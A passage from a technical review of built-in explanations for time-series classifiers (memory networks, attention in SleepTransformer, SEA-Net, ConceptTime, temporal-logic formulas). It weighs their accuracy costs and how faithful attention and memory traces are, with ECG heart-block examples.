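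La Rosa's later design, Memory Wrap, largely avoids this mixing by encoding each stored item separately. It also replaces the usual read weights with weights that can be exactly zero, so many slots have no influence. However, La Rosa designed it for images, and its slots contain other examples from the dataset, which it treats as independent of each other. An ECG version could encode each heartbeat separately and store the beats of one recording, but it would also have to store the time of each beat, since the separate encodings would not show the beats' order or spacing.

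## Other classifiers with built-in explanations

Besides memory tracking, a time-series classifier's built-in explanation can come from attention weights, evidence at each time point, named types of segment or logical formulas. All of these come at least partly from the classifier's own computation, but they don't necessarily express relations between segments. For example, SEA-Net, a classifier from October 2026, computes its explanation on the way to its decision but gives one score per time point, while Integrated Hessians, a post-hoc method, scores pairs.

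### Attention between sleep epochs

Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *SleepTransformer*, built a sleep-stage classifier that processes 21 consecutive 30-second epochs together. It turns each epoch into a table of 128 frequencies by 29 moments, and a first group of transformer layers condenses the table into a vector. A second group of layers then relates the 21 vectors to each other. Each of these layers computes a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for every epoch, and the weight that epoch $i$ gives to epoch $j$ is

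$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l}e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is a constant that depends on the size of the vectors. This works much like the read weights of a memory network, with the epochs as slots. The weights for one target epoch add up to 1, and SleepTransformer draws them as a bar chart. If the network classifies a quiet epoch as N2, a tall bar three epochs earlier could point to the spindle that accounts for the stage.

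The full table has 21 × 21 weights, one for each ordered pair of epochs, so this explanation is both built in and relational. But a tall bar doesn't show what the network found in the earlier epoch, whether that counted for or against the stage, or whether the order mattered. The published charts also come from the last of four layers, where each vector already contains information from other epochs, so a bar at epoch 3 may partly reflect epoch 2. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what a network relied on.

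Phan and colleagues show the charts for two stretches of 11 epochs, using a smaller version of the network. In one, the sleeper goes from N2 to wakefulness and then to N1. The network relies mostly on the early epochs to classify the N2 epochs and on the middle ones to classify the waking epochs, while the weights for the N1 epochs are spread out. It seems to have gathered evidence largely from epochs in the same stage. This is useful for classifying a doubtful epoch, but it isn't quite the scoring rule in which one earlier spindle decides the stage of a later epoch.

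In the other stretch, the expert scored the eighth epoch, which falls between N3 and N2, as N1, but the network classified it as N3. Phan and colleagues argue that the expert's label is doubtful because the epoch contains both the slow waves of N3 and a large K complex.

SleepTransformer also draws a heat map within each epoch by adding up the weights that each moment receives from all the others. Each weight links two moments, but the sum leaves one score per moment, so the heat map has the same limits as any other saliency map.

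Other interpretable sleep classifiers start from the scoring rules. *Performance and utility trade-off in interpretable sleep staging* (2022) cites SLEEPER, which derives typical examples from experts' rules, and SERF, which combines learned features with rules.

### Evidence from each time point

Rehman and Mondal (2026), in *SEA-Net*, treat a recording as a bag of time points in which only the bag has a label. The network has to work out which points carry the evidence. A convolutional encoder produces one vector per time point, and two small branches turn the vector for point $j$ into an importance $a_{j,k}$ between 0 and 1 and a vote $y_{j,k}$ for each class $k$. Their product is the point's evidence. The score of a class is the average of its $m$ largest pieces of evidence:

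$$e_{j,k}=a_{j,k}\,y_{j,k},\qquad Y_k=\frac1m\sum_{j\in S_k}e_{j,k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of those $m$ points. If $m$ is a tenth of the recording's length, $S_k$ contains 101 points for a signal of 1,008 steps. The explanation is the list of $e_{j,k}$ for the predicted class, usually drawn as marks over the signal.

The explanation is therefore a saliency map, although an unusual one, because the classifier averages the same numbers that the reader sees. The one small mismatch is that the map also includes evidence from points outside $S_k$, which the average leaves out. With four points at 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and $m=2$, the class score is 0.8, and the map marks the third point although it added nothing to the score.

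SEA-Net sums the evidence from each point, but a point's evidence can depend on much of the surrounding signal. The network's widest filters cover 23 steps and skip over points to reach further. Four of its blocks are enough for a point's evidence to depend on signal up to 330 steps away on either side. In an ECG sampled 360 times a second, that is nearly a second, or about one heartbeat. The encoder could therefore compare two neighbouring PR intervals and place the result at the second one. A network that computes the AND of two segments in this way could give all the evidence to the second, so the explanation would mark only that segment even though the output depends on both.

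Rehman and Mondal tested SEA-Net's maps on WebTraffic, an artificial dataset with ten classes, in which a known window of each signal contains the pattern that defines its class. They compared SEA-Net with MILLET, an earlier classifier that gives the same kind of explanation and has about ten times as many parameters. With the same training budget, SEA-Net classified 93.1% of the signals correctly and MILLET 88.8%. SEA-Net also ranked the points in the window higher, scoring 0.765 against MILLET's 0.681 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking. Rehman and Mondal also used WebTraffic to design SEA-Net, so these results probably overstate its performance.

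The same experiments exposed a fault in a common removal test, which deletes the highest-scoring points and averages the drop in the class score. Training MILLET for longer improved its result on this test almost fivefold, from 2.5 to 12.1, even though its ranking of the planted points fell from 0.681 to 0.643. The test uses the class score before it is converted to a probability, and that score has no fixed scale. Longer training makes the network more confident, so each deletion lowers the score further, whether or not the map has improved.

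### Segments that depart from a forecast

A flat stretch of signal may be ordinary after a quiet period and remarkable after a spike. ConceptTime, which Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) present in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, describes segments by this kind of difference. It starts by training a forecaster on recordings without labels. At each step the forecaster predicts the next value as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. For one channel, the surprise at the real value $x_t$ is

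$$s_t=\frac12\left(\log\sigma_t^2+\frac{(x_t-\mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Surprise is high when the forecaster was both confident and wrong. An error of 0.3 gives a surprise of about 2.2 if the standard deviation was 0.1, but only 0.05 if it was 1. ConceptTime then classifies a recording in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into a set number of segments, each 8 to 40 steps long, and places the boundaries where surprise is highest.
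2. It summarises each segment by what the forecaster expected, the shape of the errors and the timing of the surprise.
3. It compares the summary with a fixed vocabulary of segment types, by default 32, which a clustering algorithm found beforehand. Abeywickrama and colleagues call these types concepts.
4. A small transformer receives the list of segments, each with its degree of match to every concept, and predicts the class.

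The output is a sequence of concepts with examples of each. On an EEG dataset for detecting seizures, concept 2 was the most typical of seizures and concept 7 was the most typical of other activity. In one pair of recordings, five of the eight segments from the seizure recording were in the group that the forecaster predicted poorly, and seven of the eight from the other recording were in the group it predicted well.

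Surprise is relational in a sense, because it compares a segment with the signal before it. In heart block, a forecaster that had just processed PR intervals of 180 ms would predict the next QRS complex 180 ms after the start of the P wave, and would be wrong if it came at 220 ms. But the concept would show only that the signal departed from the forecast, not which earlier beats shaped the forecast. A very good forecaster would cause a different problem, because if it had learned that PR intervals lengthen in type I block, a third, still longer interval would produce no surprise.

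The final step also hides relations. The reader can see which concepts occurred and in what order, but not how the transformer combines them, and so can't tell whether the order affected the decision.

Surprise may also contribute little to ConceptTime's accuracy. Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that the useful information is the deviation from the forecast. But in their test on UCI-HAR, a dataset of movements recorded by smartphone, the network reached 87.7% accuracy when the summaries contained only the forecaster's expectations and the segment's length, and adding the errors and the surprise lowered it to 85.7%. Using a signal other than surprise to choose the segment boundaries changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on each of three datasets.

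ConceptTime can rank segments by how closely they match their nearest concept. Abeywickrama and colleagues deleted segments in this order and measured the average remaining accuracy, where lower means a better ranking. On the EEG data, this ranking gave the lowest accuracy of any method tested (0.804). On UCI-HAR, the post-hoc method GradientSHAP did slightly better (0.411 against 0.418). These results are respectable given that the ranking measures how well the concept vocabulary describes a segment, which may differ from how much the classifier used that segment.

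### Formulas that express order and duration

Signal Temporal Logic is a formal language for statements about signals over time. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, as in $x>2$. They can be combined using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. $\mathbf F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at some moment between $a$ and $b$ steps from now, and $\mathbf G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that it is true throughout that period.

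These operators can express what a saliency map cannot. In the proposed test with shapes A and B, "A and later B" and "both A and B" are different formulas:

$$\mathbf F_{[0,T]}\big(A\wedge\mathbf F_{[1,T]}B\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf F_{[0,T]}A\wedge\mathbf F_{[0,T]}B$$

Swapping the shapes makes the first formula false and leaves the second true, so someone who read only the formulas could predict which network's output would change. Formulas can express duration just as directly. If $P$ marks the start of a P wave and $Q$ the start of a QRS complex, then $\mathbf G\big(\neg P\vee\mathbf F_{[0,200]}Q\big)$ means that a QRS complex starts within 200 ms after the start of every P wave.

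Lengthening of the PR interval is harder to express. The time limits in these formulas are fixed numbers, so no formula can directly express "longer than the previous interval" for intervals of any length. One would have to list the possible cases, or give the classifier the change in PR interval from beat to beat as an extra channel. In that channel, lengthening is a change above zero, and matching intervals are a change close to zero.

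*Learning Temporal Logical Properties Discriminating ECG models of Cardiac Arrhytmias* (2013) applied such formulas to heart rhythms, learning ones that tell statistical models of ECGs apart. It argued that people can understand a formula immediately because it describes a pattern between events. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) built the explanation in more fully, using a neural network that translates directly into a formula.

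STELLE, introduced in *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, November 2025), is less direct. It generates a large set of short random formulas and measures how closely a recording matches each one. It multiplies each match score by how unusual the recording's behaviour on that formula would be in the other classes, and a small neural network uses the results to predict a class. To explain a decision, STELLE applies Integrated Gradients to this last network and picks the formulas with the highest attributions. It then adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them with "and".

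The explanation is thus partly post-hoc. The formulas are the classifier's inputs, but a separate attribution method selects them, and the classifier may not have evaluated them with their adjusted thresholds. Ferfoglia and colleagues report that, on the three datasets they examined, every explanation of a single recording excluded all training recordings from other classes. STELLE tunes the thresholds to achieve this, so the result shows that the formulas separate the classes but provides little evidence about what the network used.

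On ERing, a dataset of human movements with four channels, one explanation was

$$\mathbf F_{[30,40]}(x_1\ge 2.156)$$

This means that channel 1 reaches 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. It gives a time window for one event and relates that event to no other. A formula for a whole class contained a real relation:

$$\mathbf G_{[20,22]}\big(x_3\ge 1.5653\wedge\mathbf F_{[3,33]}(x_3\le -0.0514)\big)$$

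Channel 3 is high from step 20 to step 22 and falls below about −0.05 3 to 33 steps after each of those moments. The language allows statements about order, but the learned explanations don't have to include any.

Formulas can also become too long to read. Explanations of correctly classified ERing recordings had 3.8 symbols on average. On Epilepsy, another movement dataset, the average was 9.2 symbols for a single recording and 102 for a whole class. The class formulas gave the right answer in only 72% of cases.

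A more basic problem is that a classifier can label a recording correctly even when the recording doesn't satisfy the formula for its class. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) learned one formula per class for twelve robot-arm tasks. None of the "rotate" test recordings satisfied the formula for that class, but the classifier labelled 71% of them correctly.

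This can happen because the classifier uses the margin by which a recording satisfies or violates each formula. For $x>2$ the margin is $x-2$, so a value of 1.99 violates the formula by 0.01. If a recording violates all twelve formulas, the classifier picks the class whose formula it violates least. If a recording violates the "rotate" formula by 0.01 and every other formula by at least 0.2, the classifier labels it "rotate", and the user gets an explanation that isn't true of the recording.

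The gap was largest for "Rotate", but it appeared on all three datasets that Wang and colleagues used. The table shows the final classifiers' accuracy, how often recordings satisfied the formula for their own class, and how often they also violated the formulas for all other classes, as they should.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Own formula true | Own true, all others false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship movements | 96.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
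| Artificial paths | 99.5% | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Robot arm | 89.5% | 70.8% | 56.8% |

A doctor could at least check this kind of explanation easily. If a formula were "the PR interval exceeds 200 ms", the doctor could measure the interval.

### Shapelets, prototypes and causal graphs

Shapelet classifiers explain a decision by showing the shapelets they found in the signal. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) cuts each signal at its natural changes, uses one network to select the important segments, replaces the rest with zeros and classifies the result with a second network. On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, it selected an average of 2.4 segments per signal, covering about half of the signal. The second network receives the segments in their original positions, so it can use their order and spacing, but the explanation shows only which segments were selected, not whether their order or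 spacing mattered.

Prototype models compare the whole recording with known examples. ProtoEEG-kNN, a detector of epileptic discharges, shows the user similar EEGs from its training data. These comparisons help the user judge a wave's shape but don't link two moments of the same recording.

EXCAP, from *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series* (Wang, Cheng and Suo, 2025), divides a signal into segments and includes a causal graph. The graph links channels to outputs, so it does not supply the missing relation between earlier and later segments. The attention scores that mark the important segments come from a separate network trained beforehand, so this part of the explanation does not come entirely from the classifier.

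### The cost in accuracy

Published comparisons support the common assumption that built-in explanations reduce a classifier's accuracy, but only for some designs. Each row of the table compares a classifier with a competitor from the same source. For ConceptTime, the competitor is the best black-box classifier in each row. For SleepTransformer, it is the best earlier network with comparable data and no extra training data. For STELLE, which had twenty competitors, it is HC2, a strong ensemble of classifiers.

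| Classifier | Data | Accuracy | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleepTransformer | SHHS, sleep recordings of 5,791 people | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| SleepTransformer | SleepEDF-78, sleep recordings of 78 people | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| ConceptTime | Epilepsy, EEG | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| ConceptTime | Sleep-EDF, EEG | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| ConceptTime | UCI-HAR, movement | 88.9% | 97.3% |
| ConceptTime | average of ten UEA datasets | 71.8% | 75.4% |
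| STELLE | average of ten UEA datasets | 64% | 79% |

SleepTransformer was no less accurate than its competitor on the large dataset. On the small one it was 2.6 percentage points behind, which Phan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training it first on the large dataset raised its accuracy on the small one to 84.9%, but the competitor was not pretrained in this way. More importantly, SleepTransformer's explanation does not restrict the network. It only displays the attention weights that any transformer computes, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce accuracy.

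ConceptTime and STELLE limit the information their classifiers can use, which usually lowers accuracy. ConceptTime's classifier receives only how closely each segment matches a few concepts, not the signal itself. In a separate test on UCI-HAR, going from 32 to 128 concepts raised accuracy slightly, from 85.7% to 86.8%, though a list of 128 concepts is harder to read. Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest that ConceptTime outperforms black-box classifiers when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, it did so on the epilepsy data (97.9% against 95.4%), but it was about nine percentage points behind on Sleep-EDF and twelve behind on UCI-HAR.

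At least nine of STELLE's twenty competitors had a higher average accuracy, so Ferfoglia and colleagues are generous in calling its accuracy "competitive". On the three-class ECG dataset, STELLE was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing, while the best classifier reached 74%. That dataset has only 15 test recordings, so the result is not very reliable, but STELLE also did little better than guessing on the four-class EEG dataset (27%).

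One of those competitors was MrSEQL, which can produce a saliency map from its own weights. It averaged 76% on the same datasets, 12 points above STELLE and 3 below HC2. STELLE's lower score therefore comes more from its particular design than from having a built-in explanation. Memory tracking also provided a built-in explanation without lowering performance, since La Rosa and colleagues' network matched its LSTM baseline on the test stories.

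SEA-Net gives the clearest figure for how much built-in explanation adds to a model's size. Rehman and Mondal calculate that replacing MILLET's explanation component with an ordinary average would remove only 1,041 of MILLET's 423,707 parameters. SEA-Net averaged 81.0% accuracy on 85 UCR datasets, compared with 82.7% for MILLET under the same training and 84.5% in the original MILLET paper. MILLET also has built-in explanations, so they can't account for the difference. A wider SEA-Net reached 82.9%, which suggests that the smaller network was less accurate because of its size.

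INSHAPE's result has the same limitation, because it was compared only with other shapelet methods. It scored 84.1% on the UCR archive, and the next-best method scored 78.2%. A direct test would be to train one network twice, with and without the part that produces the explanation, on data where the order of segments determines the class. Averages over general archives are a poor substitute, because a classifier can do well on many of those datasets without relating one segment to another.

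## Whether memory reads and attention weights are faithful

Built-in explanations have a clear advantage over post-hoc ones because they show numbers that the classifier used. If a memory network gives a slot a read weight of 0.87, it uses that weight to compute its output. But the segment in that slot may not have decided the output, which also depends on what the slot contains and on everything else the network computes.

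### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input would be the same function and make the original unnecessary. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%.

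An approximation can predict a model's outputs closely and still give the wrong reason for them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

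Her argument is strongest against explanations that use a second model to imitate the first, as LIME does. It is weaker against occlusion, because an occlusion result can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when zeros replace beat 7" can be exactly true of a classifier, although it leaves out nearly everything else about it.

The argument also does not cover every number read from inside a network. Rudin usually uses "interpretable" for a model that is "constrained in model form", such as a list of three rules for predicting rearrest. She considers deep networks black boxes because they are too complicated for anyone to follow, and she includes attention maps among the explanations that leave out too much. In her example, an image classifier's attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a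 photograph of a dog. SEA-Net partly fits her definition because it averages the evidence it displays. In a memory network with an LSTM controller, only the final weighted sum is simple enough to follow.

### How a memory trace can mislead

The network of La Rosa and colleagues adds a term from the controller to a sum over the memory slots, where slot $i$ contributes $w_{t,i}W_r m_i$. The controller's term lets the network bypass its memory. On the story task, accuracy was 72.1% with this term and 68.8% without it. This shows that the memory was enough for most answers, but not that the network relied on it when both sources were available. The reverse control, keeping the controller's term and setting the reads to zero, is missing. If accuracy again stayed near 70%, the two sources would largely duplicate each other, as in the OR model.

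Classifiers with similar accuracy can still give different answers. On a two-choice task, classifiers that are right 72.1% and 68.8% of the time could disagree on anywhere from 3.3% to 59.1% of cases.

A slot can also contain information from segments before the one it is labeled with, because the controller state it stores depends on them too. For example, if the state stored at beat 3 already encodes that the PR interval is lengthening, a network that reads only that slot uses a comparison of the first three beats, even though the trace lists only beat 3.

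Another problem is that a heavily read slot may barely affect the output. The read weight is multiplied by the slot's effect on the class score, as in this invented example:

| Slot | Read weight | Effect on the class score at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

A ranking by reads puts slot 1 first, but slot 2 contributed almost six times as much, and slot 3 counted against the class.

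One of La Rosa and colleagues' stories may be an example of this. Neil takes a ferry to Sicily, and the network correctly chooses the ending in which he enjoys Sicily over one in which it is the worst place he has ever been. The premise about the ferry received 87.2% of the reads, though the ferry has little bearing on whether he enjoyed himself, and the premise that the island was beautiful received 12.7%. The ferry premise may have been read so often because it mentions Neil and Sicily, as both endings do, and the network reads by similarity. The explanation also counts only the reads made while the network processes the chosen ending. If the rejected ending produced much the same reads, the reads would explain the choice no better than Rudin's maps explain the difference between a husky and a flute.

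Finally, different read weights can give the same output, even when they select entirely different slots. If three slots would add 1, 2 and 3 to the class score at full weight, reading only slot 2 adds 2, and so does splitting the weight equally between slots 1 and 3.

Reporting the contributions $w_{t,i}W_r m_i$ instead of counting reads would correct the ranking in the table. These contributions and the controller's term add up exactly to the class score. The contributions still wouldn't show which earlier segments shaped $m_i$, or what the network would have done without that slot.

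### The dispute over attention weights

Read weights are attention weights over slots, and researchers who work on text argued over the same problems with attention in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks that turn each word of a text into a vector and predict from the attention-weighted average of the vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about a text, and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

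Attention weights agreed modestly with two other measures of word importance. Kendall's $\tau$ with gradients averaged between 0.11 and 0.50, depending on the dataset and class, and $\tau$ with the effect of removing each word averaged between 0.08 and 0.49. This is fairly weak evidence that attention weights are unfaithful, because gradients and removal are themselves imperfect measures of importance.

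Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the trained network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was", and the network's score stayed at 0.01.

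The diabetes task was partly an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction for patients with the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", are enough to determine the label. They expect attention to be less reliable when the label depends on the input in a more complex way, which is when an explanation would be most useful. A diagnosis that depends on comparing heartbeats is one such case.

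Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text without changing the part of the network that computes them, so their experiment doesn't show that any trained network would produce such weights. It is also unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result, because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the prediction is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

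They ran four tests. In the simplest, they trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. They concluded that the news tasks could not settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar across networks on short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so weights can differ greatly even when no one is searching for different ones.

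For the third test, they trained an entire second network, the adversary, to match the first network's predictions with different attention. Its training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On long film reviews, the adversary's probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its weights had a divergence of 0.405 from the original's, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. Adversaries of this kind therefore exist, though their weights are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

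The last test used attention weights to guide a much simpler network, which scores each word without access to its neighbours. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
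| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures a meaningful relation between words and labels.

The test probably shows that the highly weighted words carry information about the label, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the original network's output may not have depended on those words. An adversarial network that makes the same predictions with different attention weights doesn't prove the original weights unfaithful either. The two networks could reach those predictions in different ways, and each one's weights could reflect how it does so. The conclusions of "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" are closer than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter accept in the second paper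 that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

Two memory networks trained on the same ECGs from different random starts could make the same diagnosis but read different beats. A cardiologist shown the memory trace from one network wouldn't know how much of it came from the patient's heart rhythm and how much from the training run.

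### Later work on attention

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments. Much of the later research has looked for a better measure than the raw weight. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Rankings that combined each weight with its gradient predicted the important words better than the weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists another correction, which accounts for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. This is close to ranking memory slots by contribution instead of by reads.

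*Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why the faithfulness of attention matters when saliency methods already exist. One reason is temporal dependencies, since an attention table can have an entry for each pair of segments, which an ordinary saliency map lacks.

*CVTA* (2026) introduces a model that predicts values in irregularly sampled time series and uses attention to weight the variables. To test the weights, the paper sets those of the three most attended variables to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and measures the change in squared error, then repeats the test with the three least attended variables. Removing the least attended variables had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful.

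That result is almost guaranteed. If three variables have a combined weight of 0.02, removing them raises the other weights by about 2%, so the prediction can hardly change unless the removed vectors are very large. Squared error can also miss a change in the prediction. If the true value is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 have the same error. A stricter test would remove the variables from the data and measure the change in the prediction, because a variable with a low attention weight may still affect the model in other ways.

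### What the premise test measures

La Rosa and colleagues reason that a good explanation should be sufficient to justify the prediction, so the main test of memory tracking gives the network only the premise it read most.

Being sufficient is different from being necessary, as the three two-segment models show. Each gives 1 for the full signal:

| Model | Segment 1 alone | Segment 1 removed | Segment 1 is |
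|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |
| Averaging | 1/2 | 1/2 | partly responsible |
| OR | 1 | 1 | sufficient, not necessary |

A trace that named segment 1 would pass the premise test in the OR model, where the output doesn't need that segment, but fail it in the AND model, where the output does. The test is therefore poorly suited to heart block, because no single beat is enough to show that the PR interval is lengthening.

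According to the abstract, La Rosa and colleagues also show that removing the chosen sentences changes the prediction. But none of the paper's experiments removes only the most-read premise. The closest one keeps only the least-read premise, so a changed prediction could be due to the removal of any of the other three. In the one story they later edited, contradicting the most-read premise lowered the probability of the predicted ending but did not change the prediction.

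The test can't detect whether the model uses the order of the premises either, because a single premise has no order. Shuffling all four premises and leaving out one at a time would be simple additions.

### Tracing what a memory contains

A record of reads shows which parts of its memory a network read, but not how the contents got there. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how the contents got there for a different kind of model, the temporal graph network. This model processes events between entities, such as messages between users, and keeps a memory vector for each entity. Every relevant event updates the vector, so this memory is an internal state without separate slots. Because earlier explanation methods held the final vectors fixed, they could score only the recent events that the network used directly, and they ignored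 older events that affected the prediction through memory.

Liu and colleagues trace the vectors back with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method from 2015. It starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they added:

$$R_i=\frac{h_i w_i}{\sum_j h_j w_j}\,R$$

Here $R$ is the relevance of a unit in the network, $h_i$ is one of its inputs and $w_i$ is the weight on that input. To go back through time, the method applies the same principle to the memory update

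$$s_t=(1-g_t)\,s_{t-1}+g_t\,\tilde s_t$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is new content and the gate $g_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory it replaces. Suppose one feature of the old memory is 0.5, the new content is 1 and the gate is 0.4. The updated value is $0.3+0.4=0.7$. If this value has a relevance of 2.1, the old memory gets 0.9 and the new content gets 1.2. The method divides the latter again between the event and the memories that went into it. Repeating these steps produces a tree that reaches back through earlier events, and the relevance of all the events adds up to the output score before its conversion to a probability.

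The researchers tested the method on nine datasets, including two for recognising human actions from skeleton movements. They kept only the selected events and measured how much the prediction changed. Their method did better than four earlier ones on every dataset, and its lead over the second-best was statistically significant in 77% of comparisons on one measure and 74% on another. On two datasets, the explanations improved and then got worse as the method traced further back, and on two others shallow trees worked better. The possible number of branches doubles with each level, but explanations with ten levels took at most six seconds.

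This is good evidence that ignoring the contents of memory makes explanations worse. But keeping only the selected events is another test of sufficiency, and the proportional rule can produce very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the old memory adds 0.5 and the new content subtracts 0.4, the result is 0.1, and the basic rule divides a relevance of 1 into +5 and −4. The method also assigns no relevance to the gate, so an event that made the network keep or discard an old memory receives no relevance for that effect.

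A similar procedure could in principle show which heartbeats shaped a slot in a memory network. The trace would identify the slot, and backtracking would estimate its contents. The explanation would then be partly post-hoc, and its scores would again apply to single events rather than pairs.

### How researchers evaluate memory

Most evaluations in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues measure accuracy on the final task. This accuracy reflects the combined effect of the memory store, the method of reading it and the part of the model that makes the prediction, so it can be high even if the model ignores its memory. Most benchmarks for reasoning about time series also lack matched versions of a model with and without memory, and do not intervene on the memory itself.

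Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting four other quantities:

- Retention is whether the model can still recover a known event as it recedes into the past.
- Retrieval quality is whether the relevant record is among those retrieved, compared with random retrieval, no retrieval and, where possible, perfect retrieval.
- Temporal validity is whether the model gives less weight to memories from conditions that no longer apply.
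- Memory management is whether the model writes, updates and deletes the right entries within a fixed storage limit.

These four measures would reveal many faults, but a model could do well on all of them and still have an unfaithful trace, because it can retrieve the right record without that record affecting the output. The survey comes closer to testing faithfulness when it discusses Context is Key, a forecasting benchmark that pairs each series with text needed to forecast it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using it to check whether recalled text moves the forecast in the direction the text implies.

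### Tests that intervene on the memory

A trace can be tested directly by changing the memory and checking whether the output changes as the trace would predict. If the trace is faithful, erasing a heavily read slot should usually change the output more than erasing one that the network hardly read.

The method of erasing affects the result. In the earlier example, three slots had read weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Replacing the first slot's contents with zeros reduces its similarity to the key from 0.9 to 0 but leaves the slot in the calculation. The weights become about 0.07, 0.82 and 0.11, so the network reads mostly from the second slot. If that slot contains the same evidence, the output hardly changes, and the first slot looks irrelevant. Erasing the first two slots separately and then together would reveal the duplication, because the joint effect would be much larger than the sum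 of the separate effects.

Swapping the contents of two slots seems a natural test of order, but in La Rosa and colleagues' simplified network it can't change the output at all. The read weights depend only on content, so they move with the contents to the new slots, and the weighted sum stays the same. The swap becomes informative if the experimenter holds the read weights fixed. The read vector then changes by

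$$(w_i-w_j)(m_j-m_i)$$

Swapping the contents of a heavily read slot and a barely read one should therefore change the output, unless both contents have the same effect on it. This tests only whether the weights matter. To test whether order matters, one has to swap the segments in the recording before the network writes them to memory, as in the proposed experiment with shapes A and B.

Rewriting a segment is the most realistic of these interventions. One could change the PR interval of beat 2 from 180 to 220 ms, leave the other intervals the same, and rerun the whole network. The change in output reflects every route by which beat 2 can affect it, including through the controller and the slots of later beats. La Rosa and colleagues did this on a small scale when they edited their story.

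Copying part of the memory from one run to the other can then show which route the effect took. Suppose rewriting beat 2 lowers the probability of type I block from 0.9 to 0.3, but copying only the new contents of slot 2 into the original run lowers it to 0.8. Most of the effect then passed through the controller or later slots, so the trace would be wrong about the route even though it identified the right beat.

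The pairs in a trace need a separate test. If the log shows that the network read beat 2 at beat 9, the experimenter can block that read while leaving the slot available at every other step. This should change the output at beat 9 more than blocking a low-weight read at the same step does. Even then, the result would show only that the output at beat 9 depended on retrieving beat 2. Testing whether the network compared the two beats' PR intervals would require changing each interval separately, then both together, and calculating the second difference in the output.

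## Whether the explanations help clinicians

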